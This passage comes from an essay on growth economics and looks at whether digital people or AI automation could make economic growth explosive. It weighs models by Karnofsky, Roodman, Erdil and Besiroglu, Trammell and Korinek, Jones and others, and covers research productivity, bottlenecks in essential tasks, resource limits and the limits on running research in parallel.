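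Kremer's other test compares five regions whose societies had no contact with each other. The regions rank in the same order by population in 10,000 BC and by level of technology in 1500, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But land that could feed more people in 10,000 BC may have helped later societies in other ways.

The loop broke in the late nineteenth century. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so new ideas made people richer instead of more numerous. Growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating and has been fairly steady since 1900, as the theory predicts.

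### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines repairing the loop with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two identical people. The copy is an adult with all the original's skills and memories, so nobody has to spend twenty years raising and educating her. Each copy costs money, but people can make as many as they can pay for.

In his worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year, ten units pay for one copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 percent a year. In the second year, 110 people produce 115.5 units. If productivity keeps rising at that rate, output growth passes 30 percent after about 18 years, because each person produces more and so can pay for more copies.

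Research productivity falls in this example. The number of people soars while productivity growth stays at 5 percent, so each person contributes less and less to that growth. But the example assumes that people spend everything they produce on copies, which leaves them nothing to live on. If they spent half, growth would start at about 10 percent and pass 30 percent after 32 years.

Karnofsky adds that a growing population speeds up technological progress only if it grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Whether it does depends on how much each new idea adds to output and how many more copies of digital people that extra output can pay for.

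### Vinding's three doublings

Karnofsky bases his guess about the speed of this growth partly on a model by David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's. Roodman fitted a curve of accelerating growth to 12,000 years of economic history. If extended into the future, the curve reaches explosive growth within a couple of decades and infinite output within this century or the next. Karnofsky takes this to mean that growth would keep accelerating until limited natural resources stopped it.

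Vinding objects that the curve fits recent decades badly, as Roodman acknowledged. It misses the slowdown in growth over the last three doublings of the world economy, from about 6 percent in 1965 to about 3 percent now. On a chart covering thousands of years, a few decades of slow growth look like a small error. Vinding thinks doublings are the better measure, and by that measure the model has been wrong for the last two or three. He prefers a curve on which growth peaked around 1960 and then declines about as gradually as it rose.

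DeLong's population figures give some support to Vinding's claim that the slowdown is unprecedented. Population nearly quadrupled between the first millennium BC and the late Middle Ages, yet it was growing slightly more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. The figures therefore include an earlier period of almost two doublings in which growth did not speed up, but no such period of three doublings.

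Slower population growth accounts for somewhat less than half of the recent three-percentage-point fall in the growth of total output. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the mid-1960s and by about 1 percent around 2020. Since total output is the number of people times output per person, this directly accounts for one of the three points. It should also slow technology growth in the long run, because the number of researchers grows more slowly too. With a return to research of about a third, technology growth eventually falls by a third of a point.

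The rest of the fall in growth has several possible causes. World growth rose between 1900 and 1960 partly because poorer countries were catching up with richer ones. Davidson points out that such catching up can raise world growth without any change at the technological frontier. Growth may have fallen since then partly because this unusually rapid catching up ended. Vinding attributes some of the fall to declining innovation per person, and the evidence on research productivity supports him.

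The slowdown is a good reason not to extend Roodman's curve into the future, but it is much weaker evidence about whether digital people would make growth accelerate. In the theory behind the curve, growth accelerates when more output leads to more people, and this stopped happening before the slowdown began. If digital people made it happen again, the effect on growth would depend on how strong the feedback between output and population was.

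### The condition for acceleration

Let K stand for all the inputs that an economy can build from its own output, including machines, buildings, computers and digital workers. Economists call such inputs accumulable. If A is the level of technology, then in a simple model:

output = A × K^α

The exponent α (alpha) measures how much output depends on these inputs. Doubling them doubles output if α is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if α is 0.5, because production then also depends heavily on things nobody can build more of, such as land or human workers.

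Suppose the economy spends fixed shares of its output on new inputs and on research. Suppose also that the cost of a digital researcher stays constant, so research effort grows in proportion to research spending. If output grows by 10 percent a year for long enough, inputs and research effort will also grow by 10 percent a year.

Technology grows by λ/β times as much as research effort. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.32, that is 3.2 percent a year. The growing stock of inputs adds α × 10 percent. If α is 0.68, the two contributions add up to exactly 10 percent, and growth can continue at the same rate. If α is higher, they add up to more than 10 percent, so growth speeds up. In general:

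growth accelerates if α + λ/β > 1

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives this condition and the threshold of 0.68. The threshold falls as the return to research rises. If the return is 0.25, the lower estimate, the threshold is 0.75. Adjusting for the falling ability of researchers gives a return of about 0.6, which lowers the threshold to 0.4.

Today, α is only about 0.33, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Most of the rest goes to human workers, who can't be manufactured. If digital workers could replace them in every job, only land and other natural resources would remain fixed in supply. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts their share of income at less than 5 percent, so α would rise to about 0.95.

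Besiroglu also gives a more direct reason to expect α to be close to 1 in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A company that doubles its buildings, machines and staff can run the same process twice and produce about twice as much. Any improvement in technology would raise output further.

The table compares two economies that both start with 10 percent growth and a return to research of 0.32. In the first, α is 0.95. In the second, half of production depends on inputs that nobody can build, so α is 0.5. The calculation assumes that λ is 1 and ignores wear and tear.

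| Output compared with the start | Growth if α is 0.95 | Years taken | Growth if α is 0.5 | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 times | 11.6% | 6 | 8.6% | 7 |
| 4 times | 13.4% | 12 | 7.4% | 16 |
| 32 times | 21% | 25 | 4.7% | 52 |
| 1,024 times | 44% | 36 | 2.2% | 163 |

Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 16 percent of its previous value in the first economy and lowers it by about 14 percent in the second, even though both have the same decline in research productivity.

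This is the quantitative argument that Karnofsky asked Vinding for, and it goes against Vinding's third premise. With α at 0.95, growth accelerates as long as the return to research is above 0.05. If λ is 1, this condition holds as long as each doubling of technology makes research less than about a million times harder. Bloom and colleagues estimate that in the US economy each doubling makes research about nine times harder.

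But meeting the condition does not guarantee explosive growth soon. If the first economy started with 3 percent growth instead of 10, it would take about 140 years to reach 30 percent, and crowding would slow it further. Explosive growth within decades therefore needs a large initial jump, most of which would have to come from building digital workers quickly rather than from better ideas.

### Fast growth without new insights

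Suppose machines and digital workers produce output worth 40 percent of their cost each year, after repairs and replacements. If their owners spend half of that on more machines and digital workers, the stock and its output both grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles about every four years, even without new useful ideas.

Fixed inputs gradually slow this growth. If α is 0.95, the yield falls from 40 to about 28 percent by the time the stock has grown a thousandfold, and growth falls from 20 to 14 percent. If production can't do without one of the fixed inputs, growth could stop much earlier.

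Even if Vinding were right that most insights have already been found, growth could be several times faster than today. Growth above 30 percent would need a higher yield or more reinvestment. With half the returns reinvested, the yield would have to exceed 60 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate whether digital workers could be cheap enough to make growth accelerate. Their rough guess is that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations per second, and they put the cost of that much computing at about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. They calculate that, with no improvement in technology, the economy could grow by 30 percent a year if it saved 20 percent of its output and each digital worker were as productive as an average American.

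Their calculation seems too optimistic by a factor of about three. By their own figures for the price, speed and three-year life of a chip, $15,000 pays for one year of computing, but they treat it as the price of a worker who lasts much longer. Three years of computing would cost about $45,000, and about a third of the hardware would wear out every year. With these corrections, saving 20 percent of output would not replace the worn-out hardware, and saving 40 percent would give growth of only about 5 percent.

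The correction mostly delays the date at which Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion would hold. Computing would have to become about seven times cheaper for the estimated growth rate to return to 30 percent. They cite a trend in which the price of computing halves every two and a half years, so this would take about seven years from 2023. How much computing a digital worker needs is a larger uncertainty. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, each worker would cost ten times as much. Their estimate also leaves out the robots that digital workers would need for physical jobs.

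Weak demand could also limit growth if workers are copied but technology doesn't improve. An economy with more people normally needs more of everything, but digital workers might consume very little. Most of their output would then have to go to the same human beings, who may not want a hundred times as much of today's goods. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is some truth in this, but reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply output many times over without new technology.

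### Automating production or research

Digital workers could speed up growth by producing goods or by doing research. Trammell and Korinek consider each separately and find that automating production has the more reliable effect.

If machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, the supply of human workers no longer limits growth. Output then grows exponentially even with fixed technology, and growth accelerates if technology improves, because each generation of machines builds the next one faster. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

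Land limits this process only slightly if its share of income stays at 5 percent. In today's economy, where capital receives a third of income, a constant rate of technological improvement eventually makes output per person grow about one and a half times as fast as technology. With production fully automated, output grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology improved by 1.5 percent a year, output per person would grow by a little over 2 percent a year in today's economy, while output would grow by 30 percent a year under full automation.

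Automating research alone would speed up growth much less in the long run. Production would still need human workers, so growth in output would be limited by growth in technology and the human population. Better technology would raise output, which would pay for more automated researchers, but technology grows only a third as fast as research effort, so each round of this feedback would add less than the last. According to Trammell and Korinek, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

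There could still be a burst of growth along the way. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity had been doubling every ten months, and at that rate it would increase a hundredfold in about five and a half years. During such a burst, the virtual researchers might also work out how to automate production.

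Automated research could have better returns than human research for reasons beyond the chance to copy only the best researchers. Larger AI systems might combine ideas that are too complex for any one brain, and they might communicate better than separate people do. If the return to research rose above 1, automating research would be enough to make growth accelerate, even if production still needed people.

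In other models, growth does not accelerate. Research may depend on experiments that have to happen in sequence, so extra researchers eventually add nothing. Companies may also lose their reason to invest in research. An inventor profits only until someone invents something better, and if that takes a month instead of ten years, the profits may not cover the cost of the research. Using computers to make research cheaper wouldn't remove this limit, but governments could pay for research that companies would not.

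Falling research productivity weakens the research loop much more than the production loop. Vinding's case against lasting explosive growth would therefore be good if digital people only did research, but it is much weaker if they could also build and run factories, mines and power stations.

Economic statistics so far show little sign of either loop. Trammell and Korinek note that machines still mostly complement human workers, economic growth is not rising, and capital's share of income has risen only modestly. Extending earlier tests by the economist William Nordhaus to 2025 did not change these conclusions. Trammell and Korinek add that if research is automated first, the economy might show few signs until shortly before growth took off.

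### Objections to the 0.68 threshold

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond criticizes Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions. He expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could ever stay at 30 percent a year.

Hammond first objects to the assumption that the return to research would stay at 0.32. He expects it to fall toward zero as more automated researchers look for ideas, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He may be right that it would fall, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the return fell to 0.1 with α at 0.95, nearly all growth would come from accumulation, but growth would still accelerate. The growth rate would rise by only about 3 percent of its previous value with each doubling of output.

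He also argues that these growth models are too sensitive to their assumptions. If technology is fixed, growth fades when α is slightly below 1 and goes to infinity when α is slightly above 1. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the infinity literally. But once research improves technology, the model accelerates for any α between 0.68 and 1, so the result no longer depends on one exact value. Even with fixed technology, growth at an α of 0.95 fades so slowly that it could be very fast for decades.

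Hammond also objects that even if a single company can benefit from growing larger, the whole economy may not benefit from its own growth in the same way. A pizzeria can invest its profits in better ways to make pizza until its customers get tired of pizza and buy hamburgers instead. What the pizzeria learned may be of little use to the hamburger restaurant. If the economy keeps spreading its research over more products, a larger economy won't necessarily improve each product any faster.

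This would lower the return to research, but the estimate of 0.32 comes from productivity in the whole economy, so it should already include the effect. The more serious version of the objection is that the estimate may not hold in a very different economy. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are applying their models outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, and give this as a reason not to be confident about explosive growth.

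Hammond's objection about consumers is harder to answer. Economic output counts only what someone values, and people have limited time and attention. An economy that spent everything on building more machines would eventually produce far more than anyone wanted to buy. He compares this to the empty apartment blocks in some Chinese cities. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that energy use, chip production and military power could still grow explosively, even if the official statistics did not. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is how much the world would change, but it means accepting that growth in measured output might stay below 30 percent.

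Finally, Hammond doubts that laws and institutions could cope with such rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15. Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base and could copy what richer countries had already done. No leading economy has grown that fast for long, so China's example shows that people can build factories and cities quickly, but it doesn't show that a rich country's laws and institutions would allow it.

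### Land, energy and materials

Natural resources could limit growth even though they receive a small share of income. Water is cheap where it is plentiful, but its price would rise very quickly in a town that ran out. The physical quantities of resources are therefore a useful check on how far the economy could grow.

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Trammell and Korinek calculate that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If each unit of output continued to need as much land and energy as it does today, output could grow about 67-fold before it used all the habitable land, and about 5,000-fold before it used as much energy as sunlight delivers.

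At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would use up the land in about 16 years and the energy in about 32. These limits would allow explosive growth, but not for a century. Using resources more efficiently would make it last longer, while protecting farmland, forests and the climate would end it sooner.

Materials seem less likely to impose a fixed limit. Trammell and Korinek note that the rare-earth metals used in electronics are spread throughout the Earth's crust in low concentrations. With enough energy, miners could extract much more of them, though opening new mines takes time.

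If resources did become scarce, the difficulty of research would matter again, because output could grow only as fast as researchers found ways to get more from the same land and energy. Trammell and Korinek find that with a return to research below 1, growth would eventually slow, even if production and research were fully automated. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because resources are a small share of costs today.

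Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the chance of a bottleneck nobody has thought of. Economic growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farmers, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped growing with output. From this they calculate a 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth became ten times faster. A single case is very weak evidence for such a precise figure. They lower the estimate after looking at specific resources and conclude that such a bottleneck is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, meaning there is a 10 to 33 percent chance that it would.

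### Could hardware grow fast enough?

Vinding doubted Karnofsky's forecast mainly because of hardware. An explosion in the number of digital people requires an explosion in computing, and he saw no reason to expect one when hardware progress was slowing. He also doubted that better software could produce the energy so many computers would need.

The commenter who debated Vinding replied that the number of computers matters more than how good each one is. Even if chips stopped improving, an economy could build more chip factories, mines and power stations. Software could also improve, so that the same chips could run more digital workers. Vinding answered that without large gains in efficiency, such rapid building seemed even less likely.

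The growth of AI computing since then supports the commenter. Trammell and Korinek report that Nvidia's installed computing capacity doubled every ten months over six years, which is growth of about 130 percent a year. Some of that growth came from better chips, but much of it came from making more of them. Vinding was right that Moore's law was slowing, but total computing capacity could still grow quickly.

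Computing might not be able to keep growing at this rate. It started as a tiny part of the economy, and information-processing equipment still accounts for less than 2 percent of US output. Spending on it could rise tenfold before reaching a fifth of output. After that, computing could grow much faster than the economy only if chips kept getting cheaper or more powerful. For the feedback loop to continue, power stations and factories would then have to multiply as quickly as chips have.

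Construction delays would slow the loop too. In a simple model by Erdil and Besiroglu, investment takes a few years to become working equipment, which lowers growth to about 60 percent of what it would have been. They consider this effect small enough to ignore, but it would reduce growth from 30 percent to about 19 percent, which no longer counts as explosive. Hardware would have to be cheaper or saving higher to make up the difference.

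### Forecasts of explosive growth

Davidson concluded in 2021 that AI had at least a 10 percent chance of causing explosive growth this century. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough, and at least a one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. He also thought there was at least a 25 percent chance that growth would slow, so that by 2100 the world economy would take about 50 years to double.

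Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident. If AI that can do most or all jobs arrives this century, they consider explosive growth about as likely as not, and call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. The probabilities in both reports are judgments. The growth models show which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but not how likely those assumptions are.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson guesses that an economy run by "ems", or emulated minds, which are essentially digital people, would double about every month. He bases this partly on history, since the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry each made growth many times faster.

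The historical part of this argument rests on two transitions and very uncertain data. Hanson (2000) explains that nobody has direct estimates of world output for much of the past. His series uses figures that DeLong inferred from population growth, based on a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950, so the resulting pattern isn't independent evidence that population and output drove each other.

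Monthly doubling would also place extreme demands on manufacturing. Even if owners reinvested everything they earned, the economy's machines, computers and power supply would have to produce enough to replace themselves in about six weeks, or about three if owners reinvested only half. Digital people could think faster to meet that schedule, but they would still need factories and power stations that people or robots could build in weeks.

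## What research needs besides more minds

Research has physical requirements. A chemist needs reagents and a spectrometer, an astronomer needs a telescope, and a drug company has to wait while patients take the drug. These requirements are easy to miss in the growth models of the last two sections because economists count effective researchers by dividing all research spending, including spending on equipment, by a wage. A hundredfold increase in effective researchers therefore means a hundred times as many spectrometers and telescopes as well as scientists, but copying digital people would supply only the scientists.

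Vinding's doubts about a growth explosion depend heavily on this point. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he describes two views of what drives progress. In the first, the main bottleneck is the cognitive ability of individual minds, so growth would take off once machines could think better than people. In the second, which Vinding favors, people achieve their goals with an enormous collection of tools, and the human brain is only one of them. He therefore expects mature technologies to hold back the rest.

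The second view fits a good deal of history. People 5,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but however hard they thought, they couldn't have built an aircraft, because they had no aluminum, precision lathes or wind tunnels. But human thinking eventually produced all of those things. The difficult question about digital people is how much faster tools would improve if thinking became almost free and everything else stayed as scarce.

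### Essential tasks

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks. Scientists spend 90 of them planning, analyzing and writing, and the other 10 waiting for cells to grow in a dish. Digital people who think faster can shorten only the 90 weeks.

| Speed of the scientists | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 weeks | none |
| 10 times | 19 weeks | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 times |
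| 1,000 times | 10 weeks and 15 hours | 9.9 times |
| Infinitely fast | 10 weeks | 10 times |

Speeding up thinking from a thousand times human speed to a million times would save less than a day, because the cells in the experiment would still take just as long to grow. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Economists would call growing the cells an essential task, because no amount of success at the other tasks can replace it.

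In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added essential tasks to the theory of AI and growth. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the three economists emphasized that bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth, but also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

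In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also wrote the study of the burden of knowledge, models how essential tasks affect a laboratory with a fixed budget. He divides research into tasks done by people and tasks done by machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. In his model, the rate of progress is an average of the output at all the tasks.

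The strength of the bottlenecks depends on how a model averages productivity across tasks. In an ordinary average, high productivity at one task makes up for low productivity at another. Jones mostly uses a harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks count most. If two equally important tasks start out equally productive and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic average only doubles.

A laboratory can do somewhat better than that by moving money around. Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, and people for the rest. Suppose everything that machines already do became instant and free. With a harmonic average, a third of the delay would disappear, making progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, making them 1.5 times as fast. Progress would then be 2.25 times as fast overall, and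 further improvements in the machines could not speed it up any more.

If a share *s* of today's research spending goes to tasks that don't improve, the same reasoning gives a general limit:

maximum speed-up = (1/s)²

The next table applies this to AI that is infinitely good at everything machines do now and takes over part of the human work.

| Human research work that AI takes over | Spending on tasks that don't improve | Maximum speed-up |
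|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 50% | 1/3 | 9 times |
| 90% | 1/15 | 225 times |

The range of research tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones concludes that a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI can do about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. To reach that speed-up, AI and other research machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI could do 60 percent of the tasks, and about ten times as productive if it could do 80 percent.

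### Free researchers with scarce instruments

Digital people would create a different bottleneck, because they could do all the thinking but instruments, materials and buildings would cost as much as before. Jones doesn't work out this case, but his formula applies to it. If all human research work became free and unlimited, and the other third of research spending bought no more than it does now, progress would be at most nine times as fast. If a quarter of today's human work is manual work that digital people couldn't do, half of spending would go to tasks that don't improve, and progress would be at most four times as fast.

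Ninefold is far less than the hundredfold and millionfold increases in the earlier examples, but it doesn't rule out a burst. Technology that was growing by 1 percent a year would grow by 9 percent. In Benjamin Jones's model, progress also rises in proportion to the research budget, so a little over three times as much spending would bring growth to 30 percent, at least until research got harder. Research takes up about 3 percent of the economy, so this would mean raising its share to about a tenth. That is a lot, but countries have spent more in wartime.

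The calculation assumes that prices stay the same. Prices would probably rise if every laboratory ordered more electron microscopes at once, and manufacturers would need time to expand. A shortage of instruments would therefore be more likely to delay a burst than to prevent one.

The limit also depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. If progress depended only on the weakest task, free researchers would speed it up threefold instead of ninefold. With the weaker bottlenecks that Jones also considers, they would speed it up 27-fold.

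Jones bases his choice of a harmonic average partly on a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that the median field was close to a harmonic average. He also notes that in his own work, his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

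The evidence from teams is about people working with people, so it may not apply to a million digital chemists sharing one spectrometer. They would reorganize their work, and could plan each measurement more carefully, simulate whatever is possible and get more out of old data. Doing all this thoroughly is too expensive when a chemist's time costs more than the machine's. Jones's computer example has a similar weakness, because it shows what happened when one task became almost free, not when nearly all of them did.

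The share of tasks that depend on instruments varies a lot between fields. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because thinking makes up nearly all of the work. He thinks the gain might be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much more of the work.

Uneven progress would then create another bottleneck in the wider economy. If software improves ten times as fast as before and house building doesn't, software gets cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on houses, and overall growth depends more and more on progress in house building. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". He adds that a much smaller speed-up would still matter. If productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, living standards would rise about fiftyfold in 150 years.

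### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls essential tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test, even though computers do the calculations almost instantly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing was about to become might well have expected most workers to become obsolete, but the US economy kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

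Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much weak links limit output. They use the elasticity of substitution, which describes how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited, but below 1 total output stays finite. They assume it is 0.3. As evidence that it is below 1, they cite the share of income in American business that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 percent since 2000. Computing power grew enormously over that period, but its price fell faster than its use grew.

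They then calculate how much richer Americans would be if machines became infinitely productive at some of today's work and nothing else changed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third. At their preferred elasticity of substitution, 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about 18 percent. But they take their upper limit for the elasticity from studies of how easily capital replaces labor, which give values as high as 0.7. At 0.7, output would more than double.

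The gains in the table are one-time gains. To see what happens to growth, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume that research gets harder as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, with a β of 3.

In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical rate. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The model's output becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5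 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

In the historical version, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or only 97 percent of them. An economist in 2080 could have decades of data showing slowly rising growth and still not know whether growth would explode.

The forecasts depend on a very uncertain measurement. No statistics show what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. From its answers, they calculate that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers in their draft paper may change. Some already seem to have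 changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later talk by Charles Jones, gives 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fast version.

### When people are no longer the weak link

Bayesian Investor accepts the model but thinks Jones and Tonetti extend the wrong trend. The historical data describe machines that each did one job, but AI systems now learn things they can apply to many jobs. The author expects robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, bottlenecks would mostly be in things like energy, and growth would reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

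The date is the weak part of this objection. The author expects AI to improve quickly at physical tasks because it has done so at cognitive ones. But progress on cognitive tasks might not extend to physical ones, since engineers have found it very hard to automate walking and handling objects, which people find easy.

Jones and Tonetti forecast slow growth because human labor stays scarce and some tasks still need it. Their examples are comforting a confused patient at night and rewiring an old building. Digital people can be copied, so if they had robots to do physical work, labor would no longer be scarce. Machines would then do every task, which leads to explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model. Their slow forecast is therefore better evidence of how long the world might wait for digital people than of what would happen once there were many of them.

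Vinding's position still holds if some of the weak links don't depend on labor. A lack of instruments can limit research, though digital people and robots could build more of them. Some research also takes time no matter how many people and instruments a laboratory has.

### How many researchers can work at once

A company that doubles all its inputs can produce twice as much, but a laboratory that does the same might make each discovery twice, and the second copy would be worthless. Philip Trammell, who cowrote the review of growth theory discussed earlier and heads economics at the research organization Epoch AI, starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts, have people do them at the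 same time, and combine the results.

The crowding exponent, λ, allows for some duplication, but any value above zero still implies that enough researchers could make technology improve at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds before the factory does much better.

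He therefore adds a cap to the usual model. The research effort that counts is the amount available or the most that anyone can use at once, whichever is smaller. The cap depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining research. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would raise the cap, because engineers could test many changes at the same time. Better software for managing teams of AI agents would also raise it.

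A cap on usable research effort has very different effects from ordinary crowding. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year and λ is 0.5. In the last column of the table, the cap is 100 times today's effort.

| Increase in researchers | Growth with crowding only | Growth with crowding and a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 times | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000% | 10% |

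The two models agree until research effort reaches the cap. Trammell thinks society has usually run short of researchers before running short of ways to use them. If so, past growth would provide almost no evidence of where the cap is.

The cap could delay Karnofsky's burst. When λ is 0.5, 30 percent growth requires 900 times as many researchers. If today's tools can't make use of that many, growth won't reach 30 percent until someone improves the tools.

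### Why research can't all happen at once

The cap applies to AI research too, because no company could have enough chips to run every experiment at the same time. Trammell gives the example of a large model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers. Even if each number could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Researchers have to choose a few experiments, and they choose better once they know how the last ones turned out.

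Some experiments also have steps that must happen in order. Training an AI model involves a long series of small corrections, each depending on the one before. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. The other constraint is coordination, because a million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions are worth pursuing.

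Digital people could run at many times human speed, which would let them finish a sequence of thoughts sooner without dividing it up. If the robot factory's engineers thought a thousand times faster, ten minutes would give them about a week of thinking time, enough to find several improvements and plan them in detail. The factory would still need real time to install new machinery and test it. Trammell's cap therefore limits the gains from adding researchers more than the gains from speeding them up, and it applies most strongly where experiments are slow.

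Automated researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the original knew and can exchange data and code directly. Trammell expects this to raise the cap a great deal, but only once. A research population that keeps growing could still outgrow it.

AIs also currently have a serious disadvantage, because copies of the same model tend to share biases, as copies of one chemist would. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and a Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

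### How fast the cap would have to rise

Better technology includes better research tools, so the cap should rise over time. Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how quickly this happens once AI has automated research:

- If the cap rises at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference, and the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but the explosion takes longer.
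- If it rises only fast enough to keep technology growing exponentially, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

For example, suppose there are always more digital researchers than anyone can use, and technology is growing by 30 percent a year. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that research productivity halves each time technology doubles.

| Increase in usable researchers with each doubling of technology | Growth after one doubling | Growth after two doublings |
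|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 60% | 120% |
| 2 times | 30% | 30% |
| None | 15% | 7.5% |

In this example, growth accelerates if the number of usable researchers more than doubles whenever technology doubles. If research gets harder as fast as it has in the US economy, with a β of 3, that number would have to rise more than eightfold. For computer chips, with a β of 0.2, a rise of 15 percent would keep growth constant. So once there are more digital people than laboratories can use, falling research productivity matters again because it determines how quickly methods of working together have to improve.

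Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably cause an explosion despite the cap, partly because automated researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous. He objects to forecasts that derive a date directly from past research productivity, because they leave out how fast the cap can rise. He says this "has barely been studied".

### Feedback between fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for a fast explosion. It argues that models of a single field miss much of the feedback, because progress in one field also makes research in others more productive. For instance, better chips allow more software research, and better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also pays for more research, as in the loop in the last section.

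Growth in their model becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to research. They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, not when it passes 30 percent. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

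A simplified example with two fields shows how such a small amount of automation can matter. Suppose AI does all software research, and each doubling of research effort produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the software again. But each round brings only 0.8 times as much improvement as the last, so the gains shrink toward zero.

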